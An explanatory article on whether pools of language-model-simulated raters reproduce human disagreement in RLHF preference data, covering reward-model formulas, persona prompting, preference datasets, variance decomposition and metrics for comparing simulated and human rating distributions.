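# Can simulated annotator pools reproduce human disagreement about model outputs?

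## How ratings train a reward model, and how raters are simulated

A simulated annotator pool is a set of ratings that language models generate and a developer treats as if they came from many different people. The models usually rate another language model's outputs. Developers need such ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method behind most current chatbots. In RLHF, people compare a chatbot's responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which response they will like, and the chatbot is then trained to earn high scores from the reward model. Replacing the people with language models is far cheaper. But human raters often disagree about which response is better, and their disagreement can show what different people want, so the replacement raises the question of whether simulated ratings reproduce that disagreement.

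### From comparisons to scores

A person usually reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, though some interfaces offer a finer scale. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and the eight-point scale, with no tie option, that Anthropic used in its early work. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course that almost everyone reduces each rating to which response won before training starts.

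The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these wins and losses into scores. Each response gets a number r, and

P(a rater prefers response 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. Here, the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.41 gives 60%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. A reward model is a language model that reads the prompt and one response and outputs the score r. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

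### What becomes of a 60/40 split

Suppose 100 people compare two responses and 60 choose response 1. If d is response 1's score minus response 2's, the training loss for this pair is −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(d)). Its slope is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, where d is about 0.41.

The formula assumes that each response has one true score, the same for every rater. Each rater perceives that score plus a random error and picks the response that looks better at that moment. Under these assumptions, the 40 people who chose response 2 have the same taste as the other 60 and chose differently only because of random error. If they were asked again the next day, most of them would choose response 1.

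A very different population produces the same vote. Perhaps 60 people would always choose response 1 and 40 would always choose response 2. The fitted gap is still 0.41, and a chatbot trained against the score still leans toward response 1. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that standard methods replace a split vote with the majority's choice, which makes a 60/40 pair indistinguishable from a 100/0 pair. Developers can keep the fractions as "soft labels" instead, but the Bradley–Terry formula can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

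Treating disagreement as noise is defensible, partly because people contradict themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) also proves that when the random part of people's judgments follows the same distribution for every response, the standard method ranks responses by their average value to raters, which is roughly what a developer wants.

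Reward models can misrank responses when people disagree about them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a small nuisance, losing 1 each, while the other 20% gain 10 each (the amounts are invented). Mentioning the grant is then worth 1.2 per user on average, but it loses four comparisons out of five, so the reward model scores it lower than leaving the grant out. The paper shows that, in general, the standard method ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the alternatives. No method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, however many there are, because they record which response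 someone prefers but not how much they care. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly describes the score that results from pooling as a summary of an aggregation rule rather than a neutral "human preference".

Forced choices can also hide that raters find more than one response acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three chatbot responses as acceptable or not, with three participants per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses, so picking a single winner would have discarded a response that most raters accepted. This result is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it may seem, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The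 case for distinct viewpoints rests on the participants' written justifications.

### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Pluralistic reward models are designed to preserve differences between people. They vary in what they predict, so they also vary in how much a developer has to know about who gave each rating.

The least demanding method predicts a distribution of reward for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that outputs a mean and a variance instead of one score, and learns both from ordinary anonymous comparisons. They tested it on a public dataset in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The text explained a 0.89 share of the variation in reward on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined, so the method did detect the conflict.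 But this was a large conflict between two sets of instructions, and differences among people who follow the same instructions may be harder to detect.

Anonymous comparisons also leave the size of the spread undetermined. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. They address this with a little extra data, two coarse labels per response that record whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. A normal distribution also fits poorly when half the raters love a response and half hate it, because it has one peak and their ratings have two. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore samples rewards from a diffusion model (the technique behind many image generators), which can produce several peaks.

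*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of complete reward functions instead of one distribution per response. The set is calibrated when, for every pair of responses, the share of functions that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who chose it. To check this, a developer needs the vote share on each pair, which in practice means several raters per pair, but doesn't need to record who the raters were.

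To score groups separately, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a mixture of reward models by expectation-maximization, which alternates between sorting the preference data into groups and refitting a reward model to each group. They then train the chatbot to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. The groups found this way may not match any that people would recognize, so a developer who wants scores for countries or age brackets has to collect those attributes along with the ratings.

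Scores for individuals are the most demanding, since every rating must carry a rater's identity and each rater must supply enough of them. *LoRe* (2025) lowers the requirement by giving everyone a shared set of basis scores and each person only a short list of weights:

r_u = w_u1 · b₁ + w_u2 · b₂ + … + w_uB · b_B.

b₁ might track something like brevity and b₂ something like warmth, and w_u1 is the weight person u gives to b₁. A few comparisons from a new person should be enough to fit their weights.

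Few datasets can support this. One candidate is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They collected it in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants talked with 21 language models, scored the responses from 1 to 100, and filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave. Each score is linked to the participant's pseudonymous ID and survey answers. But the average participant took 70 minutes and produced about five conversations, which is little data for modeling one person's taste.

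More data per person may not be enough either. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal deviation, then tests how much accuracy falls without the deviations. The researchers drew 200 users, with a median of 225 comparisons each, from Community Alignment, a multi-country preference dataset. The change in accuracy was −0.0007, indistinguishable from zero. On PRISM, the deviations gave no reliable gain either. The method can detect strong personal tastes, since accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83 when the researchers planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data. So either real individual differences in these datasets are weak, or this type of model cannot express them. The paper also reports that a preprocessing bug affected the accuracies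 originally published for LoRe, which weakens the earlier evidence for personal weights.

### Building a simulated pool

All of these models need more ratings than the standard one, or better-documented ratings, and human ratings are expensive. Lambert puts a small data contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and much of the early batches discarded. Ratings also become outdated because developers want comparisons between responses from the current version of their model. The Llama 2 project, for example, collected preference data in 14 stages. A simulated rater answers in seconds and does not get tired. It can also judge the same pair again after the developer changes one word, which is useful for experiments because repeating a test on exactly the same human raters is rarely practical.

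The idea also comes from survey research, where language models answer questionnaires in place of human respondents, a practice called silicon sampling. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) traces the standard of "algorithmic fidelity" to Argyle and colleagues (2023). Under this standard, simulated answers should resemble human ones both overall and within each group.

Developers build pools in four main ways. The simplest is to send the same comparison to several language models, or to one model under several wordings, and count each combination as a rater. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 simulator of the RLHF process, did this. One rater's prompt might read:

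> You are a strict grader. Which of these two responses follows the instruction more closely? Answer 1 or 2.

Another rater's prompt might ask which response a busy reader would enjoy more. No rater in such a pool is based on an actual person. The raters disagree somewhat, but their disagreement comes from quirks of the models and the prompt wording, so researchers have to check afterward whether it resembles human disagreement.

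Demographic profiles tie the raters to a population. This is the most familiar form of persona prompting, in which the model answers as a person with a given profile:

> You are a 67-year-old retired nurse living in rural Kansas. Which of these two responses do you prefer? Answer 1 or 2.

A developer can draw the profiles from census figures so that the pool has the right share of retired nurses, but thousands of people fit any such profile, and they disagree with one another. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that estimating a group's average judgment is easier than simulating its individual members, which implicitly requires the whole range of judgments within the group.

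Richer profiles aim at one particular person. They can include interview transcripts, a statement of values or the person's earlier ratings:

> This person wrote: "Be brief and don't lecture me." Below are ten pairs of responses, with the one they chose in each. Which of these two new responses would they choose?

*PRISM-X* (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the complete profile of a real PRISM participant, including the participant's own instructions for how an AI should behave, and had it rank four assistants from best to worst. The experimenters set the model's randomness ("temperature") to 0.1, close to zero, so a simulated rater repeats itself almost exactly and nearly all the variation in the pool must come from the profiles. This method suits individual reward models because it links every rating to a particular rater.

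The last approach dispenses with individual raters and requests the whole distribution at once:

> 1,000 adults in the United States compared these two responses. What percentage preferred response 1, and what percentage preferred response 2?

The reply is a stated distribution. The other three constructions yield sampled ratings, which a developer collects one at a time and then pools. The two can differ even for the same model and question, and some studies test both. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), for example, ran a single-answer prompt and a distribution prompt on respondents from two large opinion surveys, with two Claude models and two Llama models. A stated distribution takes little compute and can serve directly as a soft label. However, if two pairs each get a 60/40 estimate, a developer can't tell whether the same people are in the majority both times, so no amount of such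 data can train separate scores for individuals.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Any of these pools can run on either a base model or an instruction-tuned model. A base model has learned only to continue text, so when given a survey question, it may answer it or write the next question on the form. An instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots, is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions, often including RLHF.

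The prompts above suit instruction-tuned models. For a base model, the developer writes the start of a document that would naturally continue with the answer. For example, to get a stated distribution, *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) used a text that introduces the estimated distribution of a population's answers, lists the question and options, and stops just before the first number.

Instruction tuning can make a model's answers more alike, which is a problem for a simulated pool that is meant to disagree. *Emulate or Estimate?* measured the word overlap between free-text answers to 59 questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average overlap was 0.08 in the base version and 0.37 after further training. For two Olmo 3 models, it rose from about 0.09 to 0.24 (7 billion parameters) and 0.27 (32 billion). The measure covers only the first 25 words of each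 answer, where chatbots often use stock openings, so some of the increase may reflect similar phrasing rather than similar opinions.

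## What it means to reproduce human disagreement

A simulated pool can show as much disagreement as a human pool, but on the wrong responses. It can also reproduce a 60/40 split with the wrong people on each side. Whether either mismatch matters depends on what caused the human disagreement.

### Where a split vote comes from

If 60% of raters prefer response 1 to response 2, the disagreement may have several causes. Some raters may be nearly indifferent and would choose differently tomorrow. The prompt or the rating guidelines may be ambiguous, so that raters are answering different questions. Individuals may have lasting tastes, such as a preference for short answers, and groups such as older and younger raters may differ on average. Xu and Jurgens sort the causes similarly, into the data, the task and the annotator. They also separate systematic variation, which a model could learn, from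 random variation, which it couldn't.

Variance puts most of these causes on one scale. Record a vote for response 1 as 1 and a vote for response 2 as 0. Each rater i has a probability p_i of choosing response 1 on any given day, and each group g has an average probability p_g. For one pair of responses, the variance of the votes is

V = V_self + V_person + V_group, where

- V_self is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which measures how inconsistent raters are with themselves;
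- V_person is the variance of p_i among members of the same group, averaged over groups;
- V_group is the variance of p_g between groups.

Ambiguity has no term of its own. A rater who always reads an unclear prompt the same way adds to V_person, and one whose reading changes from day to day adds to V_self. To isolate the effect of ambiguity, a researcher has to clarify the wording and check whether the disagreement shrinks.

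If two groups of equal size prefer response 1 at rates of 0.7 and 0.5, the overall rate is 0.6 and the total variance is V = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each group lies 0.1 from the overall rate, so V_group = 0.1² = 0.01, or about 4% of the total. The other 0.23 lies within the groups. A 20-point gap would be large in an opinion poll, but even a 40-point gap, with rates of 0.8 and 0.4, accounts for only 17% of the disagreement. A simulated pool can therefore match every group average and still miss nearly all of the variation between people. It can also get the total variance nearly right while being wrong about every group.

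A single vote from each rater isn't enough to divide the remaining 0.23 between V_self and V_person, because raters who waver and raters with fixed, opposing tastes can produce the same split. Separating the two terms requires the same person to judge the same pair twice.

### How often people agree with themselves

Few studies of chatbot responses collect repeat judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. One response in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time (51 of 75). Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

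The sample is small, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The true margin is wider because only ten people supplied the data. The researchers also selected pairs whose responses differed substantially, so agreement on ordinary pairs could be lower. Still, the remaining 32% is not far from the 25% rate of inconsistent answers that Xu and Jurgens cite for other language tasks.

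Repeat agreement translates directly into V_self. If a rater's two judgments are independent, the rater makes the same choice twice with probability p_i² + (1 − p_i)², which equals 1 − 2p_i(1 − p_i). Agreement of 0.68 therefore implies that V_self is about 0.16. If the raters in the worked example were this inconsistent, their total variance would divide as follows:

0.24 = 0.16 (self) + 0.07 (person) + 0.01 (group).

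Two-thirds of the disagreement would come from raters being inconsistent with themselves. Assuming that a rater's repeated judgments are independent makes raters look more consistent than they are, because anyone who remembers an earlier choice will tend to repeat it.

The same 68% repeat agreement also limits how well any simulation can predict one person's next choice. The limit lies between 68% and 80%, depending on how the person's uncertainty is spread across pairs. If every pair is equally uncertain, the person picks their usual favorite 80% of the time, so a perfect predictor would be right 80% of the time. If the person is certain about some pairs and chooses at random on the rest, a perfect predictor would be right only 68% of the time.

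### Which human ratings permit a test

Measuring spread on one output requires many people to rate it. Measuring structure requires the same people to rate many outputs, and measuring demographic patterns requires a record of who they are. No public dataset of ordinary chatbot preferences meets all three requirements well.

The dataset that comes closest is about safety. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, then removed 19 raters for low-quality work, leaving 104 ratings of each conversation. They had aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age group and race or ethnicity. Because every rater rated every conversation, the data show both how raters split on each one and which raters agree with each other across conversations. A companion set of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings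 each, from raters in India and the United States who each saw only part of the set. In both sets, the people talking to the chatbot had tried to provoke unsafe replies, and raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about problems such as harm, bias and misinformation. Disagreement about such questions may not resemble disagreement about which of two recipes is better.

PRISM has much richer profiles, but its participants wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has just one rater. Researchers can use it to test whether a simulation predicts a particular person's ratings, but not to see how a population would split on one response. Kirk and colleagues also warn that the 100-point scale adds some noise to each person's ratings, because placing a slider is harder than choosing the best response.

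*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected several ratings per response but removed much of the disagreement among them. About 1,000 US annotators scored pairs of responses on helpfulness and four other attributes. Three people rated each sample, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The team then kept only the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the roughly 10% of samples that still showed wide disagreement. Together with other quality checks, this excluded about half of all annotations. Chance-corrected agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 at the start of the project to 0.791, partly because of clearer instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also keeps only the three annotations that agree most.

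When five raters choose between two responses, at least three must agree, so keeping the three ratings that agree most would turn every split into a unanimous vote. HelpSteer2's five-point scale leaves more room for differences, but a simulated pool scored against the published ratings would still get credit for agreeing more than the original raters did.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual HelpSteer2 annotations, including those the filter had removed. It also released those for MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 response pairs with four annotators each. After excluding pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference, the researchers found opposing preferences on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs.

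Community Alignment is the largest of these datasets, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters per item | Information about raters |
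|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 104 after filtering | Age, gender, race or ethnicity |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 60–70 | Same, plus country |
| PRISM | Responses to their own prompts | 1 | Detailed profile, values, wishes for AI |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness and four other attributes | 3–5, of which 3 published | US-based |
| Community Alignment | Choice among four responses | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Country; subsets balanced on age, gender, ethnicity |

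Human disagreement also depends on which responses people see. Community Alignment gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on faith and others a secular one, but if both candidate replies are secular, the ratings can't reflect that difference. On 60 everyday prompts, sets of four responses from current models included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Prompting for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Community Alignment uses that method, so its annotators had more to disagree about than users of an ordinary chatbot. A simulated pool that matches these annotators might still fail on pairs of near-identical responses, or vice versa.

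### Whether recorded preferences are real

Simulating annotator disagreement presumes that the disagreement in these datasets is worth reproducing. *Diverging Preferences* argues that most of it is, because it reflects individual preference rather than annotator mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common, affecting 38% of disputed pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Underspecified requests affected 20% and 22%. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", for example, one response described the server in the first person and the other printed a database prompt and waited for a command, both sensible readings of the request. Errors in a response, such as false statements, contributed to only 14% and 24% of disputes.

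*Diverging Preferences* inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, and nobody rated the pairs again. If one response is 356 words and the other is 53, length probably explains why people split. But that doesn't show that the people who chose the shorter response prefer short answers in general, or that they would choose it again.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take this objection much further in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research, starting with a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question were nearly unrelated from one interview to the next. People often answer because someone asked, without holding any opinion, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from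 whatever the question brings to mind. The measurement can also fail, as when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

Some of their evidence comes from PRISM, where one participant rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 683 cases, a participant rated two near-identical items, and in 20% of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. The researchers classified 44 exact repeats that had inconsistent scores, attributing 57% to non-attitudes and 32% to constructed preferences. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

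They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts, not model outputs. The main reported rate of inconsistency is 36%, but the researchers judged that more than half of the pairs it is based on differed in harm. Among the 281 pairs of ratings for prompts they considered equivalent, 29% differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person rated one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and another such request 0.

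The less consistent half of annotators also rated harm about 13 points lower, and excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the inconsistency is more than symmetric noise. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may arise simply because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

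An unstable choice can still express a weak preference. If someone picks response 1 in 75% of contexts, a reward model can reasonably learn a modest lean toward response 1, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences. Better noise models, with separate parameters for each annotator or item, could also account for the inconsistency. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a noise parameter can't distinguish non-attitudes, which a developer should discard, from different understandings of "helpful," which call for rewording the question. Inattention could also contribute, but they report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. They concede that nobody yet knows how much any of this affects trained models.

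Most of this evidence concerns V_self and gives a reason to expect it to be large, especially on items like greetings, where raters have little reason to prefer one response over another. It has little bearing on V_group, because individual wavering averages out. Two groups with rates of 0.7 and 0.5 differ by 20 points however often their members change their minds. V_person could also be sizable. A rater who consistently reads "helpful" as "supportive" is a harder case. Ghafouri and colleagues would fix the questionnaire, but a developer of a personalized chatbot might reply that a person who reads the word that way probably wants supportive answers.

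A simulated pool that matches the human vote shares may therefore be partly matching noise. Only V_person and V_group are worth giving to a pluralistic reward model, and nobody can say how large V_person is without repeat ratings.

### Measuring the match

Researchers score simulated pools with several measures, which can give very different results for the same pool. Let s²_hum(j) be the variance of the human ratings of item j, and s²_sim(j) the variance of the simulated ones.

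The **ratio of variances** compares the total amount of disagreement:

ratio = Σ_j s²_sim(j) / Σ_j s²_hum(j).

A value of 1 is a match, and a lower value means that the simulated raters agree with each other too much.

The **correlation of variances** across items shows whether the pool disagrees about the same outputs as people do:

r = corr( s²_sim(j), s²_hum(j) ), computed over all items j.

The correlation between simulated and human variance across items does not measure how much the pool disagrees. A pool with one-tenth of the human variance on every item has a correlation of 1, although its ratio of simulated to human variance is only 0.1.

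**Total variation distance** compares the full distributions on one item. If P_k is the share of people who gave answer k and Q_k is the simulated share, then

TV = ½ Σ_k |P_k − Q_k|.

Total variation distance is the smallest share of ratings that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. With two options, it is the difference between the simulated and human vote shares for either option, so a simulated 70/30 split and a human 60/40 split have a distance of 0.10.

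**Earth mover's distance** also counts how far the ratings would have to move, which matters on ordered scales. If F_k and G_k are the shares of people and simulated raters who gave k points or fewer on a K-point scale, then

EMD = |F_1 − G_1| + |F_2 − G_2| + … + |F_(K−1) − G_(K−1)|.

Suppose half of the human raters give a response 1 point out of 5 and the other half give it 5. In one simulated pool, half the ratings are 1 and half are 4. In another, every rating is 1. Total variation distance is 0.5 for both pools, because half the ratings are wrong in each. Earth mover's distance also accounts for how far off the ratings are, so it is 0.5 for the first pool and 2 for the second, which has no high ratings. Many papers use cross-entropy or related divergences instead. Xu and Jurgens cite work showing that cross-entropy, and to a lesser extent the divergences, can lack symmetry or penalize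 errors unfairly, which can hide real differences between models.

The last measure, the **profile slope**, concerns demographic patterns. For group g and item j, let d_hum(g, j) be the group's average rating minus the average of all human raters. Let d_sim(g, j) be the shift that the profile causes, meaning the model's average rating with profile g minus its average without a profile. (If there is no run without a profile, the average over all profiles can serve instead.) Then

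slope = Σ d_sim(g, j) · d_hum(g, j) / Σ d_hum(g, j)², summed over all groups and items.

A slope of 1 means that, on average, the profiles move the ratings as far as the groups actually deviate. A slope of 0.5 means the profiles move the ratings half as far, and a negative slope means they move the ratings in the wrong direction. Reporting the correlation between the simulated and actual deviations also helps, because a profile that overshoots on some items and has no effect on others can still produce a slope of 1.

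### Trying the measures on imaginary pools

A simplified example makes the scores easy to check. In it, 50 younger and 50 older people compare ten pairs of responses. On five pairs, everyone chooses response 1. On the other five, every younger person chooses response 1 and every older person chooses response 2. The table shows how four simulated pools of 100 raters would score.

| Simulated pool | Ratio of variances | Correlation of variances | Average TV | Profile slope |
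|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone always chooses response 1 | 0 | undefined | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50/50 splits on five pairs picked at random, with random people on each side | 1 | about 0 | about 0.25 | about 0 |
| Correct split on every pair, with random people on each side | 1 | 1 | 0 | about 0 |
| Correct split on every pair, with younger and older swapped | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The pool with randomly placed splits has exactly as much disagreement as the human annotators, but its disagreement carries no information about which responses are contentious. A researcher who reported only the ratio of variances would miss this, because that ratio is perfect. The pool's average total variation distance is no better than that of the pool in which nobody disagrees.

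The pool with random people on each side is more misleading, because it gets the distribution right on every pair. It would work just as well for a developer who wants only soft labels. But the human raters form two camps, so any two people agree on all five disputed pairs or on none of them. The simulated raters form no camps, and two of them show this all-or-nothing agreement only about 6% of the time. Measuring one item at a time cannot reveal this difference. Xu and Jurgens describe newer metrics that test whether a model preserves the pattern of who agrees with whom, which researchers can use even when the raters are anonymous.

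The pool with swapped ages would also pass that check, because it contains two consistent camps of the right size. The camps have the wrong profiles, and only the profile slope reveals this error.

Stereotyping can go undetected in the same way. In the earlier example, the two groups prefer response 1 at rates of 0.7 and 0.5. If the simulated groups prefer it at 0.9 and 0.3, the direction of the difference is right and the overall split is still 60/40, so the ratio of variances is 1 and the total variation distance is 0. But the slope is 3, and the group difference accounts for 0.09 of the total variance of 0.24, or 38% of the disagreement instead of 4%.

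### What a few raters can't show

The imaginary examples use 100 raters, and real datasets often have three to ten. With so few, the observed vote share is a poor guide to the population. Suppose a population is split exactly 50/50 and a model predicts exactly that. If six people rate the item, the observed split will be 3–3 in only 20 of 64 equally likely outcomes. It will be 4–2 one way or the other in 30, 5–1 in 12 and 6–0 in 2. The perfect prediction therefore misses the observed share by

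(30 × 1/6 + 12 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/2) / 64 ≈ 0.16

on average. With three raters, the average miss is 0.25. It falls to 0.12 with ten and to 0.04 with the 104 of DICES-350. So an average distance of 0.16 could be a bad result on DICES-350 and a flawless one on disputed items with six raters each.

A second human panel is a natural benchmark for the simulated pool, but it is noisy too. Two panels of six drawn from the same 50/50 population differ by 0.23 on average. A simulated pool can therefore be closer to one human panel than a second human panel is, and still differ noticeably from the population.

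Small panels distort the variance measures as well. The variance of three votes, computed by dividing by three, averages only two-thirds of the population's variance, so a simulated pool of 100 would appear to disagree about 50% more than people do even if it matched them perfectly. Dividing by one less than the number of raters removes this bias. The correlation between human and simulated variances has no such simple fix. With three raters, an item that splits the population 50/50 gets a unanimous vote a quarter of the time, and one that splits it 90/10 gets a divided vote 27% of the time. Even a perfect simulation would show a correlation well below 1, so researchers need to estimate that ceiling before they call a correlation low.

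### Replacing one annotator is a different question

Another kind of evidence developers often cite for simulated raters is that a model has passed a statistical test for replacing human annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a widely applicable version that needs at least three annotators and perhaps 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one annotator aside and calculates two success rates: the share of items on which the model's rating matches the remaining annotators at least as well as that person's does, and the share on which the person's rating matches them at least as well as the model's. The model beats the person if its rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, from 0.1 for crowd workers to 0.2 for experts, that reflects the model's lower cost. The researcher repeats this for each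 annotator, correcting for the number of tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation passed with some form of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbot conversations. Of the ten tasks, this one is most like the ratings used to train reward models.

Passing the test shows that a model's answers lie near the center of human opinion. Suppose five people split 3–2 and the model sides with the majority. If a minority rater is set aside, the others split 3–1, and the model matches three of them while the excluded rater matches one. If a majority rater is set aside, the others split 2–2, and the model and the excluded rater each match two. The model therefore never does worse than the person it is compared with. Calderon and colleagues prove more generally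 that the best possible judge always gives the majority answer for categorical ratings and the mean for numerical ratings scored by squared error. A pool of 100 copies of that judge would have no spread. A model that drew each answer at random from the true human distribution would behave exactly like a typical rater, but it would score worse than that judge.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published in November 2026, adapt the idea to datasets in which different people rate different items. Their procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each. It then replaces one of the three with the model's rating and compares the agreement within the mixed panels with the agreement within the all-human ones. The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The model passes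 if, in at least 95% of the draws, agreement falls by less than a margin:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement).

Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when they reasoned step by step, and in 95 when each could use its best prompt. In 49 of the 71 cases, adding the model raised agreement above the human level. This helps if the goal is one clean label per item, but not if the goal is to preserve disagreement, because the panel now disagrees less.

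Omar and colleagues say explicitly that passing is not enough for representing different perspectives, and they use DICES-350 to show why. Four models passed when the panels came from the whole pool of raters. When they ran the test separately in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. They also propose a stricter variant, which fails a model if it raises agreement by more than the margin.

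Both variants are improvements, but each still uses only one model rating per item. A judge that gives the majority answer most of the time and a random answer otherwise could bring agreement down to the human level and pass the stricter variant, even though its deviations would fall on clear-cut items as often as on contentious ones, as in the imaginary pool with randomly placed splits. Omar and colleagues leave testing the model's whole distribution of ratings to future work.

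## How much simulated raters differ from one another

Simulated raters can differ because their profiles differ, or because a model gives different answers when prompted twice with the same profile. A realistic pool needs both kinds of variation, since people with the same profile disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. Instruction-tuned models vary very little when the profile stays the same. Most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys and from toxicity and abuse labels, not from preferences between chatbot responses. The newest model whose variation has been compared with people's in these studies is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March 2026. Much of the evidence is about GPT-4o and other models from 2023 to 2025, so stronger models released since may behave differently.

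### Drawing from a known distribution

Counting each call to a model as one rater assumes that the model draws its answer at random from the answers that people with the rater's profile would give. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested the simplest form of this assumption by telling the model the distribution. They instructed GPT-4o to output A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and repeated the request 200 times at a temperature of 1. It answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times, so the instruction affected the output only by selecting the likelier option. When the target was half 1s and half 5s, GPT-4o always returned 1. Even when the target was an equal share of each number from 1 to 5, it returned the same number in 94% of calls.

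A higher temperature barely helps. A language model gives every possible next word a score, or logit, and when only A and B are in play, the chance of A depends on the gap d between their logits and on the temperature T:

P(A) = σ(d / T).

At a temperature of 1, a 70/30 split between A and B requires a gap of 0.85 between their log-probabilities. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Getting a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at that setting B would still appear only about once in 1,600 calls. Without any instruction about probabilities, the gap was 6.5, so stating the desired distribution widened it.

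GPT-4o is just as bad at generating random numbers. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. For the same reason, having the model write a random number between 0 and 1 and then pick A if the number was below 0.7 did not make it pick A 70% of the time. The numbers it wrote ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so it picked A every time.

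Asking for 20 draws in a single reply works much better. The lists' average total variation distance from the targets was 0.03, compared with 0.52 for separate calls. But the items came in almost the same order in every list, which would not happen with independent draws, so GPT-4o was composing a list with the right proportions. Such a list can serve as 20 anonymous ratings, but nothing links a particular rating to a particular rater.

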